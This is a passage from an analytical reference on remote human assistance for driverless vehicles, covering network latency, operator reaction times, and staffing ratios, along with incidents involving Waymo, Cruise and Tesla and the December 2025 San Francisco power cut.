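The same day could yield a headline figure of 1,000, 200 or 140. Even a plain "yes" can be an intervention if the car would otherwise have stayed behind the van. Rudin and colleagues also describe workers who intervene without a request, for instance by telling a vehicle to come to a safe stop or by closing off an area to the fleet.

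The number of interventions depends on the remote operators and their screens as well as on the vehicles. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports an experiment with a visual alert that showed operators the state of a halted vehicle. When the researchers removed the alert, as they sometimes did, operators became more likely to intervene, apparently because they no longer had reassurance that they could leave the vehicle alone. The researchers had expected them to miss more occasions when they needed to step in. Some interventions in a company's log may therefore have been unnecessary.

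Markey asked the companies how often remote sessions occur and what proportion of them change the vehicle's plan. The answers would have separated two of the three counts. Waymo replied by letter that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its system. Waymo published none of the three counts, although if precautionary requests inflate the number of requests, it has a reason to publish the other two as well.

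### Delay on the network

An answer can be late because data takes time to travel or because a person takes time to think. Companies' figures for delay, or *latency*, usually cover only the travel time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the figures from the letters and follow-up correspondence. All are one-way times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

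| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to worker, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies. Waymo's are medians, so half of its transmissions take longer, and the figures don't show how much longer. May Mobility looks slow in the worst-case column mainly because it reported a worst case. Motional's times differ between the two directions, probably because video from several cameras contains much more data than a short command.

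Waymo argues that network routes affect delay more than physical distance does, noting that its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Senator Markey's staff reply that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, while the roughly 11,000 kilometres between California and the Philippines add at least 55 ms. Distance therefore accounts for about half of the extra 100 ms, so both sides are partly right.

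This dispute hardly matters for the car behind the van. Waymo's average time from request to answer, including the worker's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". If the average is ten seconds, moving the worker from Arizona to the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second, or 2%.

### The seconds a person needs

Research on people inside cars gives a rough idea of how long a person takes to respond. Rudin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of how long drivers take to resume control after their car alerts them. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average. These drivers were already on the road, but a remote assistant who takes a request from a pool has to work out where the car is and what is around it before considering the request itself.

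Psychologists call this understanding *situation awareness*. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues that someone who "drops in" on a vehicle will develop it differently than a driver does. The remote worker does not feel the car move and gets only indirect cues from its surroundings, but may have sensor data and information from other vehicles in the fleet that ordinary drivers don't have.

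Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, tested how well people respond to such a request. In their simulation, a driverless shuttle bus stopped at a busy junction where it could not get the traffic-light information it needed, and asked for help turning left. The 37 participants had to watch the oncoming vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, find a gap and press a button to send the bus through. Each did this 24 times, with three camera perspectives, with and without fog, and with and without boxes drawn from sensor data around the relevant road users.

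Collisions were more frequent in fog, and participants rated their own situation awareness substantially lower. The boxes brought results in fog close to those in clear weather, but they also made people slightly slower to decide, which the researchers had not expected. Camera perspective had no significant overall effect on collisions. The participants were ordinary drivers with little practice, so their collision rates are a poor guide to those of trained staff. The comparison between conditions is more useful, because trained staff also need to see cyclists to take them into account.

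The left turn also shows why some answers stay correct longer than others. "The van is parked" will probably still be true in a minute, but "Go now" may be wrong within two seconds. The cyclists in the simulation rode at 16.9 km/h, an average speed for city cycling, which takes them a little over a metre in 250 ms and 47 metres in ten seconds. Network delay alone seldom makes an answer out of date, but the whole exchange easily can, so it is very important that the car does its own check before it moves.

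### Why delay matters more for remote driving

A remote assistant sends one answer, and the car handles the timing. A remote driver, however, steers and brakes continuously while watching delayed video, and each correction takes effect after a further delay. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in 300 ms. If it drifts, the driver sees and corrects the drift late, and may then overcorrect because the video does not yet show the effect of the first correction.

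Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrian crossings, overtaking and changing traffic lights. Each student drove once with a 50 ms delay and twice with a 150 ms delay, once with a display that predicted the car's position and once without it. Nobody crashed at 50 ms, and there were three crashes at 150 ms with the display and three without it. The differences in crashes, completion time and workload were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people tolerate 150 ms well. That is reasonable for workload and general control, but a study of 29 people could easily miss a real increase in crashes, which are rare.

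Longer delays cause clearer problems. An earlier highway study that Musicant and colleagues review found that driving was significantly worse with a 250 ms delay, and another found that a 500 ms delay reduced speed by 30% and more than doubled deviation from the intended path. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people remotely controlled a mobile robot, and their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly at delays between 200 and 300 ms. People often slow down to compensate for delay. In *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays*, the researchers fixed the speed of their simulated car to prevent this.

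The companies' figures are not directly comparable with these thresholds, because the companies count the delay in one direction, while the simulator study by Musicant and colleagues counted the whole delay between command and response. A one-way delay of 150 ms means roughly 300 ms for the full loop, and Waymo's overseas figure means about half a second. Delays like these would be worrying for remote driving in traffic, and Waymo gives sensitivity to latency as its reason for not using remote driving.

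The vehicle itself can also add delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found in a road test over 5G that the vehicle could take up to 750 ms to follow a steering command, largely because of its own control system and steering. The researchers judged their set-up safe only below 20 km/h. Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph (about 16 km/h), which is within that limit, but without a delay figure from Tesla it is hard to say how much margin the cap leaves.

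Markey's staff found no research or federal standard that specifies how long a delay in remote assistance must be to become dangerous. A single threshold would be hard to set because the acceptable delay depends on how quickly the remote assistant's answer goes out of date.

### When no answer comes

If nobody answers, the car behind the van can stay where it is and keep looking for a way past. Other drivers can probably see it, though it now blocks the lane too. Stopping first is harder for a truck that detects an unknown object ahead on a highway. Rudin and colleagues suggest a "soft stop", in which the truck slows in stages while it waits for guidance. This gives the worker time to look and the surrounding traffic time to move around the truck. If no guidance arrives within a safe period, the truck pulls over and sends another request.

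A vehicle that loses its connection cannot receive help, even if a worker is free. Waymo's cars should then continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Rudin and colleagues recommend that vehicles carry more than one type of connection and send only basic status data when the signal is weak. They also suggest that companies map coverage and choose routes that avoid gaps.

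Senator Edward J. Markey's staff treat this as a concession, arguing that a vehicle must depend on remote workers if it stops operating when it loses contact with them. The vehicle clearly needs them to finish some trips, but whether it needs them for safety depends on whether it can reach a safe stop unaided. The companies say it can. Their letters give no figures for how often a vehicle that lost contact stopped in a live traffic lane instead of at the kerb.

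### What happens to the logs

The record of the exchange remains after the car has passed the van. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that a worker could have handled better and turns them into training simulations for staff. Motional also uses such records to train its vehicles. A path that a person has reviewed and the sensor data from that moment together become an example of what to do the next time a van blocks the lane.

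Motional reports that getting around unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance skills.

This does not by itself show that Motional's vehicles need less help. Suppose they had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 about static obstacles and 10 about everything else. If everything else stayed at 10 over the same distance, a 6% share for static obstacles would mean fewer than one interaction about them and a total of about 11. But if the total stayed at 100, 6 would be about static obstacles, and everything else would have grown from 10 to 94. The percentages fit both cases. They do show that static obstacles became about 140 times rarer relative to other reasons for help, which is decent evidence that the vehicles got better at handling them.

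A rate per mile would be more informative. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen "materially" over time but gives no numbers. Even published numbers would need interpretation, because a company can reduce requests by changing the rules for sending them. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would cross intersections with dead traffic lights "more decisively". This should reduce confirmation checks even if the cars are no better at crossing.

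## How remote help fails

Remote help can fail at three points. A vehicle may need help but send no request, leaving the operations centre unaware of the problem, so a fall in requests is an improvement only if the vehicles did not need help. A vehicle may also request help but do something dangerous before a person could answer. Once a worker connects, the worker's answer or steering may be wrong. Each failure needs its own fix, because better training for remote assistants does nothing about a missing request and a faster network does not correct a wrong answer.

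### When no request comes

If a vehicle's software misreads the scene with high confidence, it does not request help, so the operations centre may not notice one of the car's worst errors.

Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones looks like this kind of failure, although the public evidence does not prove it. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

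Waymo described the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a defect report it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives figures for the autumn from a later filing. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports the dates given by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars.

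| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | Five more did the same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not stated | Eight entries into closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered a construction closure, according to the DMV |
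| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic |
| 9 November | Not stated | Three cars entered closed lanes, according to Waymo |

The two November entries that each involve three cars may be one event with two dates. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". If Waymo's date for the event is right, three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days after that change.

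Waymo said that in the May entries the system failed to recognise the work zone, gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Either explanation could account for a missing request for help. Software that fails to recognise a closure treats the lane as open, and software that detects the cones but ranks a nearby truck as the greater danger may still be highly confident in its plan.

The public record does not show whether any of the cars requested help. Waymo mentions no requests in its filings on the spring events, and neither Waymo nor the DMV mentioned any in their press statements about November. The best clue is a change in Waymo's recall report. In the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In the version of 2 July, it added that it had enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that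 enters a freeway work zone. Waymo evidently thought that its workers had been able to do too little once a car was inside. The cars may never have requested help, or they may have requested it from workers who lacked the tools to respond.

A passenger's account is weak evidence for the first possibility. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a rider who posted in May that the car had gone through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. A car waiting for advice would more likely have slowed down or stopped. But this is one frightened passenger's description, and it doesn't show what the car was sending to the operations centre.

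Even a prompt request might have come too late, because vehicles generally act on remote help only once they have stopped. A car at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in ten seconds, so it would have to stop on the freeway to get an answer before reaching the cones, and stopping there is also dangerous.

Remote staff could have done more for the cars that came later. The Phoenix closures were planned, so someone could have marked them as off limits before any car set out. Waymo's remedy includes operational changes of this kind. In the Bay Area, a worker who noticed the first entry could have closed that stretch to the rest of the fleet without waiting for a request. Waymo gives no times for the seven entries, so it is unclear whether anyone had that chance. The cluster is still worrying, because cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones.

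The car on Interstate 280 met what Californians call a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them and clear a stretch of road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past the police before an officer blocked it. Since the car was moving rather than waiting for an answer, it more likely never requested help than received bad advice.

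### The recall and the freeway ban

Waymo took its cars off freeways after some entered closed lanes in May, and it recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It began updating their software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but passengers could not take freeway trips again until late July. By October, the cars were entering closed lanes again.

The DMV then barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway, effective 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into active work zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Extra remote staff would probably not satisfy that condition, because it concerns the automated driving system.

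Waymo replied that the entries on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume. It also paused freeway rides in all its other markets. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It also gives Waymo's broader defence, that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure is relevant to the service's overall safety, but less relevant to road workers, whose safety depends on traffic staying on the other side of the cones.

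On 19 November, Waymo filed two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had updated its software for hand signals before it filed. At the end of November it still had no software fix for closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways instead.

### Harm before anyone can answer

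On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. The car therefore started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

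In January 2024, Cruise published a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to investigate, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to the report, remote workers noted that they had seen and heard the impact and that the car was already pulling over. The first clip to reach the remote assistance centre lasted three seconds and ended before the dragging. One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

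No remote worker could realistically have prevented the dragging. The car moved 20 feet at no more than 7.7 mph, which takes at least 1.8 seconds, and probably three or four counting the time to speed up and slow down. Even a driver already in the car needs nearly three seconds on average to take over, and a remote worker would also have needed to realise that someone was under the car and have a way to stop it.

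This case weakens the companies' argument that a late answer causes only a delay because the vehicle can reach a safe stop by itself. Pulling over was Cruise's safe-stop routine, and it caused the second set of injuries. A safe stop depends on what the vehicle has perceived, just as ordinary driving does, and its perception may be least reliable in a collision. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. The software was the right thing to fix, since faster or better-trained remote staff would not have helped.

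A later Waymo crash in Santa Monica, California, went differently. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, the car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit a student on foot. The student fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services, and only later directed the car to move to the kerb.

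In Santa Monica, the car stayed where it was until a person had assessed the situation, which is how remote help is supposed to work after a collision. But the student had walked away and nobody was under the car, so the incident does not show that Waymo's software would detect a trapped person.

Staying still can also be unsafe. A car stopped in a freeway lane may cause a crash. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars waiting for overstretched remote staff held up traffic at junctions.

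### A wrong answer in Austin

The best public record of a wrong answer is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video. Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, events on a street in Austin, Texas, went as follows:

1. A westbound school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both of its stop arms out.
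2. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car went past, in the lane next to the Waymo.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same.

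There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the assistant answered "No". Four cars had already driven past the bus, and one guess is that this made it look as if it had finished loading. Overseas staff and network delay, two common suspicions about remote help, do not fit this case. The assistant was in the United States, and the stop arms stayed out throughout, so a delay is very unlikely to have made the answer out of date.

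Six vehicles illegally passed the bus, five of them presumably driven by people. The sixth, a Waymo, correctly stopped before any other vehicle did and sent a question about the right hazard. It then passed the bus because the remote helper answered incorrectly.

Waymo told Senator Markey that its system can use or reject advice, and that it rejects unsafe path suggestions. In Austin, the system accepted a false answer of "No" to a safety question and acted on it. This disproves the broad assurance that the system will catch unsafe advice, though one case is not enough to estimate how often it fails to. It does not disprove the narrower assurance about paths, because the answer was not a path suggestion.

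But the narrower assurance offers less protection than it appears to. Drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may suddenly step into the road, and a check for obstacles cannot detect a child still hidden by the bus. Waymo made a related argument about earlier violations, writing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the sensors designed to detect and avoid people kept working while its cars drove past buses. That reduces the danger, but stopping also protects a child whom the sensors would detect too late.

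A wrong "Yes" from the assistant would have made the car wait perhaps a minute for signals that weren't on, while a wrong "No" can kill someone. A cautious design would therefore make "No" harder to give, for instance by requiring a second worker to confirm it, or by keeping the car stopped until its own sensors also indicate that the signals are off. Either safeguard would take Waymo some time and hold up some traffic, but that seems minor compared with the danger of illegally passing a school bus.

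### The same violation with a different cause

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses came from its software. In September 2025, the company widely deployed a release that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour. It finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

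The car in Austin passed the bus eight weeks after that update. Judging by the NTSB's sequence of events, it stayed stopped until the remote assistant answered, so the repaired part of the software may have worked as intended. The repair dealt with the system's priorities and could not correct a remote assistant's mistake.

A software fault and a wrong answer from a remote helper look the same to an onlooker, which makes it difficult to judge whether the recall worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair date. Some may involve remaining software faults and others wrong answers. Investigators need the record of each request and reply to tell them apart, because a count of violations includes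 both.

The NTSB is investigating another Austin case, from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

### Wrong steering

Tesla has had at least three crashes with a remote worker in control. Electrek (2026) describes the first, in Austin in July 2025. The automated driving system was not moving the car forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote worker took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb. The car then hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

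The second crash happened in Austin in January 2026, again with a monitor on board and no passengers. The third, in Houston, became public in July 2026. The car was moving at 2 mph and did not need a tow, and nobody was hurt.

The car in the July 2025 crash had an automated system, a monitor on board and a remote driver, but it still hit a fence. The short account does not establish whether the monitor could have stopped the car in time, or was expected to. When control passes to a second person, each may assume the other is watching the kerb. If onboard collision avoidance was active during the remote drive, it did not prevent the crash.

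Network delay may have contributed, but the speeds were too low for it to be the full explanation. At 2 mph, a car moves less than half a metre in half a second. That distance matters when the obstacle is already very close, but a driver with a poor view of the bumper could make the same mistake without any delay. Tesla's 10 mph cap is more reliable at limiting the damage from such mistakes than at preventing them.

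Remote driving featured in three of the 22 separate crash reports Tesla had filed for its automated driving system by then, or about 14%. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, so it probably accounts for less than 1% of the fleet's miles. Even at 1%, its share of the crashes would be about 14 times its share of the miles. Part of that gap exists because remote workers take over in difficult spots where the software has already failed to continue. The comparison also counts a scrape at walking pace the same as a serious crash.

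These cases support Waymo's reluctance to let anyone drive its cars remotely, though not conclusively. Without remote driving, a stuck car may have to wait on a junction or a tram line, and clearing the road sooner could be worth an occasional damaged fence. Judging that would require knowing how many remote drives ended without a crash and how long the cars would otherwise have been stuck.

The three crashes were also hard to find. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its crashes until May 2026, when it released 17 of them, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* recounts. Even after that, a search of the federal data for crashes with a remote operator would have found only the Houston one, the first for which Tesla had entered the remote code. In all its other reports, Tesla had left the field blank or listed an operator inside the car.

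## How many vehicles one remote worker can serve

A remote assistant can help only one car at a time. Some people cite the number of vehicles per remote worker as evidence that driverless cars hardly need help, and others cite it as evidence that the workers have too many cars to handle. The ratio limits how much help the cars can be getting, but it allows for more than it might appear to.

### On duty and on the payroll

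The *staffing ratio* is the number of vehicles in a fleet divided by the number of remote workers on duty at one time. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide, or about 43 vehicles per worker. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave 70 as the number of operators Waymo employs, which understates the workforce. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 294 full-time workers, or roughly one for every ten vehicles, before allowing for holidays and illness.

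Both numbers in the ratio are also too large for judging how much help each car can get on the road. At any given time, some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging. The 70 workers include the Event Response Team, and others spend part of their time checking whether a car is empty or clean.

Total staff per vehicle also counts people who don't work remotely. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo describes remote assistants as a relatively small part of a workforce that includes mechanics, electricians, depot security and professional drivers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research suggesting that robotaxi services spread a driver's work across other roles. A company could therefore increase its number of vehicles per remote worker by sending roadside crews to more of its stuck cars, even if the cars got stuck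 just as often.

The latest available count of workers is from February. To keep the same ratio, Waymo would need 93 to 105 people on duty for its current 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, and about 470 for the planned 20,000. Waymo says it expects to need fewer because requests per mile keep falling.

Other companies' ratios are hard to compare with Waymo's. Before it closed, Cruise reported one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. In China, according to the website Human Progress, regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. The required ratio reflects the regulators' caution as well as the cars' need for help, and an operator responsible for three cars may also be watching them continuously.

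### What 70 workers could do

Waymo does not publish the share of driving time its cars spend connected to a remote worker, but its totals are enough to work out an upper limit. The calculation is this reference's own, and the average speed is an assumption:

1. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour.
2. Seventy workers supply 70 × 3,600 = 252,000 seconds of work an hour.
3. If each worker serves one car at a time, that makes at most 10.6 worker-seconds per mile.
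4. At an average of 15 mph, a mile takes 240 seconds, so a worker can be connected for at most 4.4% of driving time.

The last figure would be 2.9% at an assumed speed of 10 mph and 7.4% at 25 mph. All these figures are far too low for people to be driving the fleet remotely, which would take one driver for each moving car. At 15 mph, about 1,600 Waymo cars would be moving at any one time, and Waymo had one worker for every 23 of them.

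The same figures are consistent with many brief help sessions. The possible number depends on how long each session lasts, which Waymo says is typically "only seconds".

| Average session | Shortest average distance between sessions, workers always busy | The same, workers busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.9 miles |
| 20 seconds | 1.9 miles | 3.8 miles |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 miles | 11.3 miles |
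| 120 seconds | 11.3 miles | 22.7 miles |

Waymo's cars drove about ten miles for each ride they gave, including miles without a passenger. With 20-second sessions, the 70 workers could have helped every car about five times per ride. The true rate is probably much lower, since no company could keep all its workers busy every second without making cars wait, but we can't confirm that from the staffing ratio alone.

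Human Progress goes further, arguing that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the cars must handle the vast majority of situations "without requesting human input". Waymo does have too few agents to drive its robotaxis by remote control. But the ratio doesn't limit how many requests the cars send, because a request that the system resolves before anyone answers takes almost none of an agent's time.

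### Why a shared pool works, and when it stops working

An example with 70 workers helps show why Waymo's shared pool of assistants is efficient. If their sessions average 20 seconds, together they can finish 210 sessions a minute. If the fleet sends 105 requests a minute that need an answer (an invented number), the average worker is busy half the time.

If each worker had a fixed group of cars, half of all requests would arrive while that worker was busy, and the average wait would be about 20 seconds. In the shared pool, fewer than one request in a million would have to wait at all. On average 35 workers are busy, and random variation typically moves that number by about six in either direction, so all 70 are almost never busy at once. (Both results come from standard queueing formulas, which assume that requests arrive at random and that session lengths vary.)

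The formulas also assume that requests are *independent*, meaning that a request from one car does not make a request from another more likely. Requests caused by double-parked vans in Phoenix and Los Angeles are close to independent, but those caused by dead traffic lights in the same city are not, because one power cut can disable many lights at once.

Suppose that a power cut adds 165 requests a minute, bringing the total to 270, which is 60 more than the pool can answer. At that rate, 300 cars would be waiting after five minutes, and the next car to send a request would wait nearly a minute and a half. The queue would then grow more slowly, since waiting cars send no further requests, but it would level off only once enough cars were standing still.

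Sessions may also take longer in an emergency. If the average rose from 20 seconds to 40, the pool could finish only 105 sessions a minute, and ordinary requests alone would use all its capacity. One reason to expect longer sessions is that robotaxis can block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out on the Stanford CIS website that some did so in photographs from San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. He doubts that remote assistance designed to treat every car separately can easily do that.

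When cities share a pool of remote workers, a surge in requests from San Francisco could delay an answer for a car in Phoenix, unless the software reserves some workers for other cities or ranks requests by urgency.

### One person's attention

Researchers who study drones and robots call the number of machines one person can manage *fan-out*. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a machine can be left alone divided by the time each interaction takes, plus one. If a car drives for seven minutes between requests and each request takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 420/20 + 1, or 22 cars.

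This simple version leaves out the time machines spend waiting for a person. Missy Cummings, an engineer now at George Mason University, and Paul Mitchell added waiting time in a 2008 study of simulated drones. They counted time lost while the operator got reoriented, while drones queued for attention, and while the operator failed to notice that a drone needed help. Their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because of the delay in noticing. Even in a highly automated set-up where the operator dealt only with exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

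Waymo's robotaxis send a request when they need help, so the remote assistant does not have to notice which car needs it. That should reduce the largest loss found in the drone study. The assistant still needs time to get reoriented, and if this adds ten seconds to a 20-second session, the same workers can serve a third fewer requests.

The work can be tiring even if no session is difficult. A worker who is busy half the time with 20-second sessions handles 90 an hour, or about 700 in an eight-hour shift. The companies limit fatigue in different ways. Interiano describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, with three or four working days a week. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's assistants typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts and lets tired workers log out whenever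 they like, which immediately removes them from the pool.

The right to log out is sensible on an ordinary day, but workers probably find it hardest to use during a surge, when each one who leaves makes the queue longer. Waymo also measures its assistants by how quickly they handle requests and how often they are correct. In the example above, if the workers shortened their sessions from 20 seconds to 15, the pool could finish 280 a minute, enough to meet the surge without new staff. But hurrying is dangerous if it produces more answers like the "No" that sent a car past a school bus in Austin.

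### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed account of what followed at Waymo is the company's own. Waymo (2026) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Together they give this timeline:

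| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests to confirm that a junction is safe to cross rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
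| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is fully blocking a street near a working fire; one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (KQED wrote of more than 1,500 robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped several times.) Waymo reports that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure includes cars that drove on after waiting for a remote worker to answer, so it doesn't show that the cars solved the problem themselves. In the remaining stops, someone had to come and move the car. Waymo counted 62 cars retrieved by its own crews or tow trucks and two moved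 by emergency workers, while the city counted at least four moved by emergency workers.

Waymo reasonably objects that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, since some had ordinary causes such as congestion. The total also leaves out how long each stop lasted and where it was, so a two-minute pause in a queue counts the same as blocking a junction for an hour. Waymo treats the durations and locations as confidential.

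The city's figures, by contrast, are an undercount, because its staff were too busy to record everything. They logged 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo had blocked a bus or tram, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

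The queue formed because, according to the filing, a car that requests confirmation that it may cross at a dead light waits until a worker answers. Such requests are an exception to what Waymo told Markey less than three weeks later, that its system resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. For this type of request, at least, the number of available workers determined how long a car stood at the junction.

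Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, notes that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to its cars. The event that stopped the cars thus also overloaded the line the city needed to report them. The hotline had also failed in a smaller emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

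Network trouble may have added to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach a worker. Waymo does not list this as a cause in its filing, and the surge of requests that did reach its workers is enough to explain much of what happened.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. There is good evidence of a management failure, since Waymo kept offering rides for almost an hour after answers began to slow. The Voice of San Francisco reports two of Waymo's reasons: it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. But the software also contributed, because Waymo had kept the confirmation rule from its early deployment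 unchanged as the fleet grew.

### What has changed since

Waymo can prevent another such queue by reducing requests, adding workers or taking cars off the road. It has worked on all three.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. In the queue example, cutting the 165 extra requests by 40% would bring the total down to 204 a minute, just within the pool's capacity, and waits would shrink from minutes to seconds. This is probably the most effective of the changes for a power cut, but it removes a human check from junctions that may be unusually dangerous. Waymo reported that police had to direct traffic by hand at some of them during the blackout. Hogan reports that the November 2026 recall over hand signals concerned junctions where police were directing traffic, so a car that crosses more decisively could also be more likely to ignore an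 officer.

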